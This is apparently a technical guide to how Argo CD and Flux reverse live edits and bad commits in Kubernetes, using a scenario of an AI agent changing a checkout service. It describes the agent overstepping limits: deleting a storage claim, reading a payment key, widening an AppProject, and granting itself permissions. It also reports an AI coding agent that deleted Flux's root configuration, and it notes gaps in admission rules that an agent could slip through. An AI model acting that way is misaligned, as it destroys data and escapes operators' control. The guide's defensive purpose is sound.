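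Both controllers also recreate the missing storage claim as a new object with the same name. In an exercise in Red Hat Scholars' *Argo CD Self-Healing Capabilities*, the reader deletes a notification banner from the cluster and can recognise Argo CD's replacement by its age, which restarts from zero. The new banner is as good as the original, but a new storage claim may not be.

While the edit was live, it also affected things that the controller does not reset. The three extra Pods could use up to 1.5 GiB more memory, which may have kept other programs from starting on the same nodes. If each Pod opens 20 database connections, six Pods open 120, and a database limited to 100 would have refused some. Debug logs can contain customer details, and the log store keeps them after Flux has removed the variable. If three Pods were too few for the afternoon's traffic, the edit may also have helped,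 and the correction makes checkout slow again while the team is still looking for the cause.

### Alerting and rejecting as alternatives

A team that doesn't want automatic reversal during an incident can have the controller report drift without correcting it. Argo CD does this with self-heal off, and Flux does it for Helm releases in `warn` mode. The engineer on duty can then decide whether to keep the agent's 6 replicas. The customer in the annotated-tag case wanted this option so they could test settings on a live cluster.

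Alerting works only if somebody acts on the alert. In the documented set-up, Flux could send an event about the six replicas 15 minutes after the edit, and the edit then stays until a person or a Helm upgrade changes it. Alerting is therefore better for changes that are harmful to undo suddenly, such as extra capacity, than for changes that are dangerous to leave in place, such as a weaker security setting.

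Kubernetes can also reject the edit at admission, before the API server stores it. Config Sync, Google's GitOps controller, has an optional drift prevention feature that rejects writes at admission if they conflict with the configuration in Git. Argo CD and Flux users can write their own admission rules to similar effect, exempting the GitOps controller and Kubernetes' built-in controllers.

Rejecting an edit has two advantages over reversing it. No Pod starts or stops, so there are no effects to clean up. The agent also gets an error in reply to its command and can propose a commit instead, whereas a reversal sends it no message.

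Its coverage depends on how carefully the team writes the rules. `kubectl scale` writes to the Deployment's `scale` subresource, which Kubernetes treats separately from the Deployment itself. A rule that lists only `deployments` would therefore let the agent's scaling through, so the team has to list `deployments/scale` as well. The rule also has to cover deletion, which is a separate operation, or the agent can still delete the claim. A rule that protects only objects declared in Git would let the ConfigMap checkout-tuning through.

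An admission rule that blocks the agent also blocks an engineer making an emergency repair, unless the team provides an exception. Checks that run as separate programs can also fail, so the team must choose whether the API server then rejects every write the check covers or allows them all. If the agent does not need to change live objects, withholding write permission is simpler. Admission rules are more useful when the agent must write some fields or objects but not others.

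A team could also combine these approaches by rejecting changes to the payment service's image and memory limit, letting Flux or Argo CD reverse most other drift, and reporting changes to the replica count without reversing them.

### Finding out who made the edit

After a controller overwrites an edit, the Deployment contains little evidence of it, and Git contains none. In `managedFields`, the controller owns `replicas` again. Under Argo CD, the entry for `LOG_LEVEL` remains, with a time and the manager name `kubectl-set`. That name identifies only the program, so an engineer who ran the same command would have left the same name.

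Kubernetes events record part of the sequence. The Deployment controller emits one when it scales the Pods from 3 to 6 and another when it scales them back. Argo CD and Flux also emit events about their own work by default. With debug logging on, Flux also logs the drift in a Helm release in detail. These records can show that the replica count changed and that a controller corrected it, but not who made the first change. Kubernetes deletes events after one hour by default, so they may be gone by the time someone investigates.

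The API server's audit log can name the writer. It records requests with the user, the time, the object and the program that sent them. For the agent's scaling, an entry would look roughly like this, with several fields left out:

```yaml
verb: patch
user:
  username: system:serviceaccount:ops:checkout-agent
userAgent: kubectl/v1.35.0
objectRef:
  resource: deployments
  subresource: scale
  namespace: shop
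  name: checkout
requestObject:
  spec:
    replicas: 6
requestReceivedTimestamp: "2026-10-06T14:12:08Z"
```

The controller's correction appears as a later entry under the controller's account, so an investigator can work out from the two entries how long the edit was live.

The API server writes no audit log unless the control plane's operator gives it an audit policy, a file that sets how much to record for which requests. At the Metadata level, the log leaves out `requestObject`, so it would show that the agent scaled checkout at 14:12 but not to what number. The next level, Request, includes the content but takes more storage. For Secrets, it would also copy passwords into the log, so a policy usually needs different levels for different kinds of object.

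The user name in the audit log shows only whose credentials were used. In the example, the agent has its own service account, an identity that Kubernetes provides for programs. If an engineer had started the agent with a personal login, the log would attribute the scaling, the variable, the ConfigMap and the deleted claim to the engineer.

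## Undoing a change by reverting its commit

A GitOps controller does not reverse a bad commit, because the commit's content becomes the desired state. The usual fix is to add a revert commit, which the controller applies like any other.

Suppose the web shop takes away the agent's write access to the cluster, lets it commit to the repository instead, and asks it to reduce memory use. The cluster matches Git at the start. Early one morning the agent makes a commit, going by overnight measurements. The commit adds a manifest for the ConfigMap checkout-tuning, with the connection settings that the agent wants to try out, and lowers the memory limit in the Deployment:

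```diff
         resources:
           limits:
-            memory: 512Mi
+            memory: 128Mi
```

The program can start with 128 MiB of memory but needs about 300 MiB when busy. The rollout completes without trouble because the manifest defines no readiness check, so Kubernetes counts each new Pod as ready once its container is running. When customers arrive, the containers run out of memory and the operating system starts killing them. Kubernetes restarts them, they run out of memory again, and most payments fail.

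### What git revert does

An engineer finds the agent's commit and runs `git revert` with its hash. Git creates a new commit that reverses the agent's changes, setting the limit back to 512Mi and deleting the ConfigMap's file. According to Git's manual, the engineer's copy of the repository must have no uncommitted changes when the command runs.

`git revert` undoes only the commit the engineer names. If a colleague released checkout 1.8.3 after the agent's commit, the revert leaves the new image in place and changes only the limit and the ConfigMap.

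Many teams merge pull requests with a merge commit, which has two parents: the tracked branch as it was, and the proposed branch. To revert a merge commit, the engineer has to specify which parent to return to, and `-m 1` selects the tracked branch. The agent's branch still counts as merged after the revert. If the agent adds a corrected memory limit to the same branch and merges it again, Git brings in only the new commit, and the ConfigMap stays out of the repository. To get it back, the team has to revert the revert commit.

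If the agent spread its work over several commits, the engineer can give `git revert` a range. With the `-n` option, Git reverses them all in the working files without committing, so the engineer can make one commit for colleagues to review.

### From the revert to a recovered service

How long recovery takes depends on people, the controller and Kubernetes. Assume that:

- writing, reviewing and merging the revert takes 5 minutes
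- the merge comes at a random moment between two checks of the repository
- rendering and applying checkout's plain YAML takes 10 seconds
- a new Pod takes 20 seconds to start

Argo CD polls Git every two to three minutes, so it detects the merge after about 75 seconds on average and 180 seconds at most. A webhook removes this wait by having the Git host notify Argo CD of each push. Argo CD's *Webhook Configuration* lists GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket, Azure DevOps and Gogs as supported hosts.

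Flux checks for new commits at the interval set in the GitRepository. The production example in Flux's documentation uses one minute, so the average wait is 30 seconds. The example's Kustomization has an interval of 60 minutes, but a new revision triggers reconciliation immediately. With these settings, a `kubectl` edit can last an hour, while Flux picks up a revert commit within a minute. Flux also accepts webhooks through a Receiver object. Since version 2.9, an automated pipeline can trigger a Receiver with `flux trigger receiver`, according to Flux's release announcement.

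Once the controller has applied the manifest, Kubernetes replaces the Pods. The 75% minimum rounds up to three Pods for checkout, so Kubernetes adds one new Pod, waits until it is ready, removes an old one and repeats the process. Three rounds of 20 seconds each take a minute.

| Step, in seconds | Argo CD, polling | Argo CD, webhook | Flux, one-minute polling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, review and merge the revert | 300 | 300 | 300 |
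| Detect the new commit (average) | 75 | about 0 | 30 |
| Render and apply | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Replace three Pods | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 445 | 370 | 400 |

The totals run from a little over 6 minutes to almost 7½. In the worst case, the total with polling is 9 minutes 10 seconds for Argo CD and 7 minutes 10 seconds for Flux. People account for most of the time, so a webhook saves only about a sixth of the total. If the engineer pushes the revert straight to the tracked branch in 30 seconds, the total is 175 seconds with Argo CD's polling and 100 with a webhook.

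The merge can take longer if the manifests share a repository with the program's source code, because the revert may then have to wait for a full build. Argo CD's *Best Practices* recommends a separate repository for configuration, partly for this reason. The apply step can also take a long time if the application has thousands of objects, because an automated sync applies all of them by default. The setting `ApplyOutOfSyncOnly=true`, described in Argo CD's *Sync Options*, limits the sync to objects that are out of sync.

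The last step is to check that the service works. Argo CD can show "Synced" while the new Pods are still starting, because it reports health separately. With `wait: true`, Flux marks the Kustomization as ready only after every object has passed its health check. But the agent's commit passed the same check early that morning, before the traffic came, so the team should also check whether payments are going through.

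### Pruning objects that the bad commit added

The revert also removes the checkout-tuning manifest from Git. The controller applied this ConfigMap, so the tracking annotation or the inventory records that it belongs to checkout. The controller deletes the live ConfigMap only if pruning is on.

Argo CD leaves pruning off by default for automated sync, as a safety mechanism. A team can turn it on by adding `prune: true` next to `selfHeal`, or leave it off and select pruning in a manual sync.

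An unused ConfigMap does no harm, but other leftovers can keep the service down. Suppose the agent's commit had also added a NetworkPolicy, an object that restricts which Pods can communicate, and the policy cut checkout off from its database. Reverting the commit removes the policy from Git and restores the memory limit to 512Mi, but with pruning off, the policy stays in the cluster and still blocks the database. Argo CD shows the application as OutOfSync, and an engineer who assumes the leftover object is harmless will look for the fault elsewhere.

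Even with pruning on, Argo CD's automated sync won't delete all of an application's resources. If the agent had created a folder for a new cache service, with its own Application, reverting that commit would leave the Application with no manifests, and the cache would keep running. The rule prevents a mistake such as a wrong folder path from deleting everything, and a team can turn it off with `allowEmpty: true`. The rule applies only when no manifests are left, so it doesn't stop a commit that deletes all but one.

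In Flux, `prune` is a required field. If it is true, Flux deletes every object in the inventory that is missing from the new revision. Flux deletes in the background and continues reconciling, whereas Argo CD by default uses Kubernetes' foreground deletion, which removes dependants such as a Deployment's Pods before the object itself.

Flux also prunes when somebody deletes the Kustomization object itself. Teams often keep Kustomizations in Git too, so a revert can delete one. If the agent's commit added a Kustomization for the cache, the `deletionPolicy` field determines what happens to the cache's objects after the revert. By default it follows `prune`. `Orphan` leaves the objects in the cluster, `Delete` removes them whatever `prune` is set to, and `WaitForTermination` removes them and waits until they are gone or the timeout runs out.

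### Exempting objects from pruning

Some objects are too important to lose to a mistaken commit. The storage claim checkout-reports is one, because recreating the claim may not bring back the reports. In Argo CD, an annotation on the object exempts it:

```yaml
metadata:
  annotations:
    argocd.argoproj.io/sync-options: Prune=false
```

The Flux equivalent is `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/prune: disabled`, which the Flux documentation suggests for namespaces and storage. If the agent deletes the claim's manifest, the controller keeps the live claim because it still has the annotation. To delete the claim, the agent would need to remove the annotation in one commit, wait for the controller to apply it, and then remove the manifest in a second commit.

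Argo CD has two further settings that look safer than leaving pruning fully on, but both can hold up a revert:

- With `Prune=confirm`, the sync stops before deleting the object and stays unfinished until somebody approves. Argo CD runs one sync at a time for each application, so if the agent's commit removed the claim and nobody has answered the prompt, the revert waits behind it.
- With `PruneLast=true`, Argo CD prunes only after all other objects are healthy. If checkout can't become healthy without its database, the NetworkPolicy that blocks the database stays in place, because Argo CD would delete it only once checkout is healthy.

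### Sync rules that delay or block a revert

Argo CD's limit of one automated sync per commit does not stop a revert. Git calculates a commit's hash from its parent, author and time as well as its files, so the revert commit has a new hash even if its files are identical to those in an earlier commit.

The rule against repeating a failed sync can keep a revert from taking effect. If the sync of the revert fails, perhaps because the API server is overloaded, the correct memory limit is in Git but the bad one stays live in the cluster until someone intervenes. Any new commit, even an empty one, starts another sync because it has a new hash.

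Automatic retries solve that problem but can cause another. Suppose the sync of the agent's commit fails because an admission rule rejects one of its objects. With the five retries in the user guide's example, Argo CD keeps trying for more than two and a half minutes. Unless the team sets `refresh`, the retries keep using the commit that the sync started with, and the revert has to wait. With `limit: -1`, which means unlimited retries, it could wait until somebody stops the sync. A safer configuration is:

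```yaml
spec:
  syncPolicy:
    retry:
      limit: 5
      refresh: true
```

In Flux, the usual obstacle to a revert is a health check that takes a long time to fail. Suppose the agent's commit had named an image that doesn't exist. Kubernetes starts one new Pod, cannot download the image, and leaves the three old Pods running. Customers notice nothing, but Flux waits for the rollout until the timeout, which is three minutes in the production example. If an engineer merges the revert one minute after Flux applied the bad commit, Flux doesn't act on it for another two minutes. With a ten-minute timeout, the wait would be nine minutes.

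Flux 2.7 added an option, `CancelHealthCheckOnNewRevision`, that ends the running health check when a new revision arrives (Flux, 2025). Version 2.8 extended the option to Helm releases and to other triggers, such as a change to the Kustomization's own settings or a manual `flux reconcile` (Flux, 2026). The option was still off by default in 2.8, and the 2.9 announcement lists no change to that default. For Helm releases, the project recommends also turning on `DefaultToRetryOnFailure`, because a release can otherwise get stuck after the cancellation.

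### Why Argo CD's rollback command is not a shortcut

Argo CD also has a rollback command, which redeploys an earlier version from the application's sync history without a new commit. It doesn't work while automated sync is on. Otherwise, automated sync would apply the agent's commit again, since the tracked branch would still contain it.

An engineer who wants to use the command therefore has to turn off automated sync, roll back, merge a revert, and then turn automated sync on again. Turning it on before the merge would bring the 128Mi limit back. If an ApplicationSet (an object that generates Applications from a template) manages the Application, changing its automated sync field has no effect.

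Under the earlier assumptions, a rollback that takes 30 seconds to set up and a revert pushed directly with a webhook both restore the service in 100 seconds. The direct push also leaves Git correct. Rollback is more useful when the team can't merge quickly, for example because the Git host is down.

### Reverts that restore different software

A revert restores the text of the manifests, but the same text can result in different software. The tag `1.8.2` is a label in the registry, the server that stores images, and anyone with permission can move it to another build. The agent's commit didn't touch the image, but the revert still replaces all three Pods, and any node without a copy of `checkout:1.8.2` has to download it. If somebody rebuilt 1.8.2 last week, that node can get the new build. By default, nodes reuse a copy they already have, so Pods on different nodes may run different builds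 under the same tag.

A digest avoids this because it is a hash of the image's content, so `checkout@sha256:` followed by the digest always refers to the same build. Flux can also set the digest in the Kustomization's `images` field, which leaves the Deployment's manifest unchanged. Teams that deploy by pushing new builds to a tag such as `latest` have no commit to revert after a bad release.

Helm charts and Kustomize bases can change in the same way. If the repository allows any 4.x version of a chart, restoring last month's files still installs the newest 4.x chart. Argo CD's best-practice guide gives the example of a Kustomize file that points to the latest state of another repository, and recommends a tag or commit hash instead. A commit hash is stricter, since people can move tags.

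Argo CD's cache has no entry for a new revert commit, so the repo server has to render it afresh. An upstream change from the past few hours may therefore reach the cluster together with the revert, and the team may well blame the revert for the new behaviour.

Akuity, a company founded by Argo CD's creators, points out that most teams keep only the inputs in Git, such as templates and values, and not the manifests that reach the cluster. It recommends rendering the manifests beforehand and storing the finished YAML in Git or a registry. Akuity sells Argo CD services, but its argument holds for reverts, since reverting finished YAML restores exactly the manifests that the cluster had before. Reviewers also see the actual changes to the manifests. However, teams must add a rendering step before each merge and read larger diffs, and finished YAML that contains an image tag still has the tag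 problem.

### Conflicts with later commits

Git can revert a commit automatically only if later commits haven't changed the same lines. Suppose that during the outage, before anyone has found the cause, a colleague raises the limit from 128Mi to 256Mi. Payments still fail, because the program needs 300 MiB. When the engineer tries to revert the agent's commit, Git stops with a conflict because the line now contains 256Mi instead of 128Mi.

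The engineer can set the limit to 512Mi in the file and run `git revert --continue`, or run `git revert --abort` to return to the state before the revert. Reverting the colleague's commit first and the agent's second avoids the conflict. Each hurried fix to the same line adds to this work, so it is usually quicker to revert first and look for a better limit afterwards.

A revert can be wrong even when Git completes it without a conflict. Suppose a later commit made the Deployment read its connection settings from checkout-tuning, the ConfigMap that the agent's commit added. The two commits changed different files, so Git reports no conflict when it reverts the agent's commit, and the Deployment then refers to a ConfigMap that is no longer in Git.

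If pruning is on, the controller deletes the ConfigMap, so new Pods cannot start. The rollout stalls, and the old Pods keep running with too little memory. If pruning is off, the leftover ConfigMap lets the new Pods start, and the mistake stays hidden until somebody deletes the object or builds a new cluster from Git. A server-side dry run would not catch the mistake, because the API server accepts a Deployment that refers to a missing ConfigMap.

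## What a GitOps controller cannot restore

A GitOps controller sends manifests to the API server both when it applies a revert commit and when it corrects drift. It can therefore restore anything that a manifest contains, such as a replica count, an image name or a request for storage. It cannot restore application data, such as a shop's order history, because manifests don't contain it.

After an agent's mistake, Argo CD or Flux can restore only what it could rebuild in an empty cluster from the same Git repository. It could rebuild the checkout Deployment there within minutes, but not the order reports or a password that somebody had typed straight into the old cluster.

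### Stored data

After action (d), the controller recreates the claim checkout-reports with the same name and size. The reports themselves were on a volume, and the fate of that volume depends on its reclaim policy:

- Under `Delete`, Kubernetes removes both the PersistentVolume object and the disk behind it. Volumes that the cluster creates on request take their policy from the storage class, where the default is `Delete`.
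- Under `Retain`, Kubernetes keeps both. The volume enters a phase called Released, from which an administrator can still recover the data by hand, according to Kubernetes' *Change the Reclaim Policy of a PersistentVolume*.

The recreated claim is empty under either policy. Kubernetes doesn't give a Released volume to a new claim, even one with the same name, because the volume still holds the previous user's data. Kubernetes creates a new volume instead. Argo CD then shows the application as "Synced", and the nightly job writes its next report without an error. The team may not notice the loss until somebody looks for an old report.

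Reverting a commit can cause the same problem on a larger scale. InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)* describes an outage caused by a pull request that gave a new Argo CD Application the name of an existing one. Argo CD replaced the old Application and deleted its workload, which was the core of the company's cloud database service.

The engineers began to revert the commit but stopped almost immediately, because the revert would have made Argo CD create a new instance of the service without the customers' data. Most of the volumes had the `Retain` policy, so the team recreated the claims by hand and attached them to the old volumes. The volumes of one component, Zookeeper, had disappeared, and the team restored them from an hourly backup made with Velero, an open-source backup tool for Kubernetes. Full recovery took just under six hours, and the company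 reports that it lost no data.

If the volume behind checkout-reports had the `Retain` policy, the team could get the reports back in four steps:

1. Copy any newer reports off the new volume.
2. In the old volume's `claimRef` field, which still points to the deleted claim, remove the claim's unique ID and version but keep its name and namespace. Only a claim called checkout-reports can then take the volume.
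3. Add the old volume's name to the claim's manifest in Git, as `volumeName`.
4. Delete the new claim. The controller recreates it with `volumeName`, and Kubernetes connects it to the old volume.

The API server rejects the change from step 3 while the new claim is bound to its own volume. Flux retries automatically, but Argo CD doesn't repeat a failed automated sync, so someone may have to start a sync manually after step 4.

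*When One Line Took Thousands of Websites Offline* (Barros and Henschel, 2023) describes an outage after which engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the edit from step 2. A bug in the deployment tool connected one component of a production cluster, which could delete projects, to the staging environment (a copy for testing). The engineers reset the cluster's configuration to the last working state 39 minutes after the faulty push, but this did not bring the sites back. They restored Kubernetes objects from Velero backups, reattached the retained volumes and asked the database team for help. They recovered the last of the cluster's resources about 25 hours after the push.

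A team can switch a volume to `Retain` with one `kubectl patch` command, but only while the volume still exists. The annotations that exempt an object from pruning would not have prevented the deletion, because they restrict only the controller and the agent deleted the claim with kubectl.

### Deletions that spread

Deleting a Kubernetes namespace deletes everything in it. InfluxData now exempts its Namespace objects from pruning as well as its databases, because Argo CD might otherwise prune a namespace and so delete an exempt database inside it.

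Deleting a custom resource definition, which adds a new kind of object to the Kubernetes API, has a similar effect. According to the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.36, deleting a definition also deletes every object of that kind, and a recreated definition starts out empty. If the agent deletes the definition for TLS certificates, the controller restores the definition and the certificate objects declared in Git, but not those that engineers or other programs created directly in the cluster. In Flux, if another Kustomization with a 60-minute interval manages the definition, restoring the declared certificates can also take 60 minutes, because the API server rejects them until the definition exists again.

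Sealed Secrets, a tool that keeps encrypted passwords in custom objects, carries the same risk. After a user reported trouble with an upgrade, someone replied on GitHub that losing all sealed secrets was expected if the user had deleted the definition, and that a warning was beyond Argo CD's scope.

Deleting an Argo CD Application can also start a cascade, but it deletes everything the Application manages only if the Application has Argo CD's finalizer. A finalizer is an entry in an object's metadata that delays the object's deletion until a controller has cleaned up. Adevinta, a classifieds company, lost an Application that had created privileges and custom resource definitions in a cluster, but those objects survived because nobody had set finalizers.

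Finalizers can also block a restoration. Once Kubernetes has marked an object for deletion, nobody can cancel the deletion. If an administrator has removed the controller that should clean up, the object stays half-deleted and its name stays taken, so a GitOps controller can't create a replacement. Octopus Deploy describes this "deletion limbo" as a result of removing Argo CD's components after accidentally deleting applications.

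### Finished Jobs and schema changes

A Kubernetes Job runs a program to completion. Teams often use Jobs to change a database's schema (its tables and columns) when they release a new version. Suppose release 1.8.3 of checkout included a Job that dropped a column which 1.8.2 still reads. A revert commit brings back the old image but not the column, so the old program's queries that read it fail.

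With pruning on, the controller also deletes the Job, but this only removes the record of a program that has already run. To repair the database, the team has to add the column again and fill it from a backup. Many teams avoid this by waiting until a later release to drop a column, when no version they might roll back to needs it.

Recreating a Job can also do harm. If an agent tidies up by deleting a finished Job that Git still declares, the controller creates the Job again and Kubernetes runs it a second time. A Job that sends invoices would then send them all again, though a well-written schema change would do nothing on the second run. The same can happen without an agent, because Kubernetes can delete finished Jobs after a set time.

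### Effects outside the cluster

If the agent tests checkout by placing ten orders through the live shop, the shop charges ten cards and sends ten emails. Even if the controller reverses every edit the agent made, somebody still has to refund the payments and write to the customers.

Reading a Secret causes no drift because it changes nothing. If the agent read the key for the payment provider, the key may now be in the agent's logs or in a message it sent, and the team has to get a new one from the provider. The team must also replace the key wherever the desired state comes from. If an engineer changes only the live Secret and Git still holds the old key in encrypted form, the controller restores the old key.

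An agent with cloud provider credentials can change a firewall or a storage bucket without sending anything to the Kubernetes API server. Argo CD and Flux don't read those settings, so they can't detect the change.

### Cloud resources under reconciliation

Crossplane, an open-source project, and Config Connector, a Google product for Google Cloud, extend reconciliation to cloud resources. They add custom kinds to Kubernetes so that a manifest can declare a bucket or a database server. Their controllers compare the declaration with the real resource through the cloud provider's API.

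For example, Argo CD or Flux keeps the object in the cluster in line with Git, and Crossplane keeps the bucket in line with the object. If the agent makes the bucket public through the provider's command line, Argo CD finds no drift, because the object in the cluster hasn't changed. If the manifest declares the bucket private, Crossplane detects the difference and makes it private again.

Neither loop restores data. If the agent deletes the bucket, Crossplane creates an empty one. Deleting the Kubernetes object is just as dangerous, because Crossplane then deletes the real resource. *Accident-Proofing Argo CD Deployments* warns that deleting the object for a bucket in S3, Amazon's storage service, destroys the bucket and all of its data. This slightly overstates the risk, since Amazon won't delete a bucket until something empties it. Many other cloud resources have no such safeguard by default.

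Crossplane also has a deletion policy that can leave the real resource in place when its object is deleted. When the GitOps controller recreates the object, Crossplane can take over the existing bucket with its files. Barros and Henschel conclude from CERN's outage that automation should be able to adopt existing resources.

### Objects nobody declared

The ConfigMap checkout-tuning from action (c) stays in the cluster until somebody deletes it, because pruning removes only objects that the controller applied. The same is true of more dangerous objects, such as a Service that exposes an internal program to the internet or a scheduled task that runs every hour.

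Argo CD can report such objects through *Orphaned Resources Monitoring*, which defines an orphaned resource as a top-level namespaced object that doesn't belong to any Application. A team turns the feature on for an AppProject, Argo CD's grouping of Applications. Each Application in the project whose target namespace contains orphans then gets a warning, and the team can find the orphans with the "Show Orphaned" filter and delete them there.

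The definition excludes objects outside any namespace, so the report would miss an agent that used a ClusterRoleBinding to give itself permissions across the whole cluster. The feature can also slow Argo CD down in namespaces with many objects that Argo CD doesn't manage, and its maintainers recommend the feature only for projects with well-scoped namespaces. This leaves out the system namespaces, where an unexpected object may matter most.

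### Fields that Kubernetes does not allow to change

Kubernetes doesn't allow some fields to change after an object is created, including a Deployment's `selector`, the labels it uses to recognise its Pods. Suppose the agent deletes the checkout Deployment and recreates it with `app: checkout-v2` as its selector. The controller detects the drift and tries to restore the original selector, but the API server rejects the change.

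In Flux, one rejected manifest can hold up corrections to all the other objects in the same Kustomization, because Flux does its dry runs before it applies anything.

The only way to restore the selector is to delete the Deployment and create a new one. Flux does this automatically if a team sets `force: true` in the Kustomization or adds the annotation `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/force: enabled` to a single object. Flux's documentation recommends using the annotation, and only until the change is made, because replacing an object can cause downtime. Argo CD has a similar sync option, `Force=true`, which teams combine with `Replace=true`.

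Replacing checkout causes a short outage, but replacing a storage claim can delete its data. A claim's storage class also can't be changed after creation, so if the agent had recreated checkout-reports with another class, a forced replacement would delete that claim and, under the `Delete` policy, everything written to its volume since then.

### The controller's own configuration and credentials

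Argo CD and Flux reconcile their own settings, such as Applications, Kustomizations and repository credentials, only if they are declared in Git and another Application or Kustomization manages them. If nothing manages checkout's Application, an agent can point it to another branch, and the controller then enforces whatever that branch contains.

AppProjects are sensitive because they also limit which repositories an Application may deploy from and where it may deploy to. The argocd-agent project runs Argo CD across many clusters. It installs a component called "agent" on each workload cluster, which is ordinary Argo CD software, not an AI agent. In managed mode, a central cluster holds the configuration, and the component copies it to the workload cluster. According to the argocd-agent documentation, the component reverts local changes to Applications.

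The agent did not revert direct updates to AppProjects and repository settings, according to Red Hat's *Direct updates on AppProject/Repository must be reverted by the agent*, issue GITOPS-7785. Red Hat lists the issue as unresolved. The release notes for *0.9.0*, dated 4 June 2026, list no fix, though another release may have one.

On an affected version, an AI agent could edit an AppProject to allow deployments to every namespace, and the edit would stay. According to argocd-agent's *AppProject synchronization (managed agents)*, the central cluster passes on later changes to an AppProject and sends all AppProjects whenever a workload cluster connects. Either event would probably overwrite the edit, but a stable cluster might go weeks without one.

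A controller can also delete its own configuration. Blended Labs' *How I took down prod* describes how, on 29 June 2026, an AI coding agent removed a block of YAML that it took for a duplicate. The block declared `flux-system`, the Kustomization at the root of everything Flux managed in that cluster, so Flux pruned that Kustomization when it applied the commit.

The engineer restored the file in Git four minutes after the bad commit, but Flux no longer had an object configuring it to apply the folder, so he had to apply the restored configuration by hand. The services returned within about 11 minutes of his noticing the problem. The post is inconsistent about whether the programs stopped running or only stopped being managed. It mentions no lost data, and such a quick recovery would be unlikely if volumes had been lost too.

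Some credentials can't come from Git. Flux needs a key to read a private repository, so it can't fetch that key from the same repository. Flux can also decrypt Secrets that a team stores encrypted in Git, using a private key that it reads from a Secret in the cluster. If the agent deletes the Secret that holds this key, Flux can't build any folder that depends on it, and putting the key in Git unencrypted would defeat its purpose. The team needs a copy elsewhere, or it can use a cloud provider's key service, which Flux can access without a stored key.

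### When part of the loop is down

While the GitOps controller is down, nothing reverses an agent's edit, and Kubernetes' built-in controllers carry it out as usual. When the GitOps controller starts again, it compares the live state with Git, so it finds the difference even though it wasn't running when the edit was made.

If the Git host is down, Flux can continue to correct drift using its copy of the repository in the cluster, but it can't fetch a revert commit. By default, that copy is in temporary storage, so it disappears if its Pod is replaced during the outage. Argo CD can continue for a while with cached manifests, but it stops correcting the application when it needs to read the repository again and can't. If somebody has deleted the repository, Argo CD can't generate the manifests, so it can't delete the application with its objects, according to Argo CD's *FAQ*. Any engineer's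 full clone can replace the lost repository.

If the API server is down, neither the agent nor the controller can change anything, though containers that are already running generally continue. The controller may therefore be unable to revert a bad change that brings down the API server. The blog ahmet.im summarises an hours-long outage at OpenAI in which a new monitoring service overwhelmed the API servers. Deleting that service from Git would not have helped once the API servers were overwhelmed.

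### Recovery by type of change

The first four rows of this table list the agent's changes to checkout, and the rest list the other cases above. The table describes what happens when drift correction is on and no ignore rule applies.

| The agent's action | What the controller restores | What remains | Other means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Scales checkout from 3 replicas to 6 | `replicas: 3` | Any requests that failed in the meantime | Usually none needed |
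| (b) Adds `LOG_LEVEL=debug` | Flux removes the variable; Argo CD doesn't | Debug entries in the log store, perhaps with customer details | Remove the variable by hand; delete the log entries |
| (c) Creates the ConfigMap checkout-tuning | Nothing | The ConfigMap | Find it in the orphan report, then delete it or declare it in Git |
| (d) Deletes the claim checkout-reports | An empty claim with the same name | The old volume under `Retain`; nothing under `Delete` | Reattach the old volume, or restore a backup |
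| Deletes a custom resource definition | The definition and the objects declared in Git | Gaps where undeclared objects were | Velero or another backup of the cluster's objects |
| Releases a version whose Job drops a database column | The old image, after a revert commit | The changed schema | A new schema change and a database backup |
| Reads the payment provider's key | Nothing, because there is no drift | An exposed key | Get a new key and replace the old one in Git |
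| Deletes a bucket that Crossplane manages | Nothing; Crossplane creates an empty bucket | No files | Older file versions or a backup, if the team kept them |
| Recreates checkout with another selector | Nothing, unless the team allows forced replacement | The wrong selector | Delete the Deployment and let the controller create it again |
| Widens an AppProject that Git doesn't declare | Nothing | The wider permissions | Reset it by hand, then declare it in Git |

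## When a controller and another writer keep overwriting each other

So far the agent has made each edit to checkout only once. If another writer reapplies its value after every correction, the field switches back and forth for as long as both writers run. Google Cloud's documentation for Config Sync calls this a "controller fight". Most known fights are between two ordinary programs that both work as designed, and the standard example involves an autoscaler.

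### An autoscaler against a replica count in Git

HorizontalPodAutoscaler, Kubernetes' built-in autoscaler, checks the load every 15 seconds by default. Suppose the web shop sets one up for checkout, with a target of 50 requests per second for each Pod. At 300 requests per second, the autoscaler sets `replicas` to 300 ÷ 50 = 6, but the manifest in Git still has 3. If Flux reconciles checkout every 10 minutes, each pass has the same result:

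1. Flux resets the count from 6 to 3, and Kubernetes stops three Pods.
2. The remaining Pods receive 100 requests per second each, twice the target.
3. At its next check, the autoscaler sets the count to 6 again, and the new Pods take 20 seconds to start.

Checkout therefore runs at half capacity for up to 35 seconds every ten minutes. Payments slow down each time, even though the manifest, the autoscaler and Flux all look correct.

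The damage can be worse if Git has the higher replica count. Flux's August 2026 post on ignore rules describes a small cluster where the manifest's count was far above the HorizontalPodAutoscaler's minimum. At each pass, Flux raised the Deployment to the manifest's count, which was more than the cluster could hold. The cluster autoscaler, which adds and removes nodes, started a new node for the extra Pods. Moments later the HorizontalPodAutoscaler cut the Deployment back to its minimum, and the cluster autoscaler removed the idle node. The cycle repeated at every interval and ended in a SEV2 incident, the second most serious grade on many companies' scales. The post doesn't give the incident's length or cost.

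Some writers don't repeat a change after the controller reverses it. kube-green shuts down test environments outside working hours. In the evening it saves the replica counts in a Secret and sets them to 0, and in the morning it restores them. The blog post *The Argo CD Ownership Conflict* describes kube-green shutting down a Deployment at 20:00 and Argo CD restoring its replicas within five seconds. Neither program showed an error. Because kube-green doesn't write again until morning, the Pods ran all night, and a team that looked only at kube-green's schedule would have believed they were off.

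### Detecting a fight

When a controller and another writer keep overwriting each other, two metadata fields on the object change quickly, which makes the conflict visible. Kubernetes raises `metadata.generation` whenever the spec changes and gives `metadata.resourceVersion` a new value at every write, including status updates.

Config Sync checks for these conflicts itself. If an object it manages receives more than five updates a minute, Config Sync logs the drift and reports error KNV2005 in the status of its RootSync or RepoSync, the objects that specify which repository to follow. Google Cloud's sample message reports a rate of "approximately 6 times per minute" and a possible fight with another controller.

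That threshold suits fast fights. The autoscaler and Flux in the checkout example write twice every ten minutes, and kube-green and Argo CD wrote twice in an evening, so both pairs stay far below it. For slow fights, an engineer can note the Deployment's generation and compare it a day later. In the checkout example, it would have risen by 288 after a day's 144 rounds. An autoscaler also raises the generation during normal scaling, so a field that keeps switching between the same two values is better evidence of a fight.

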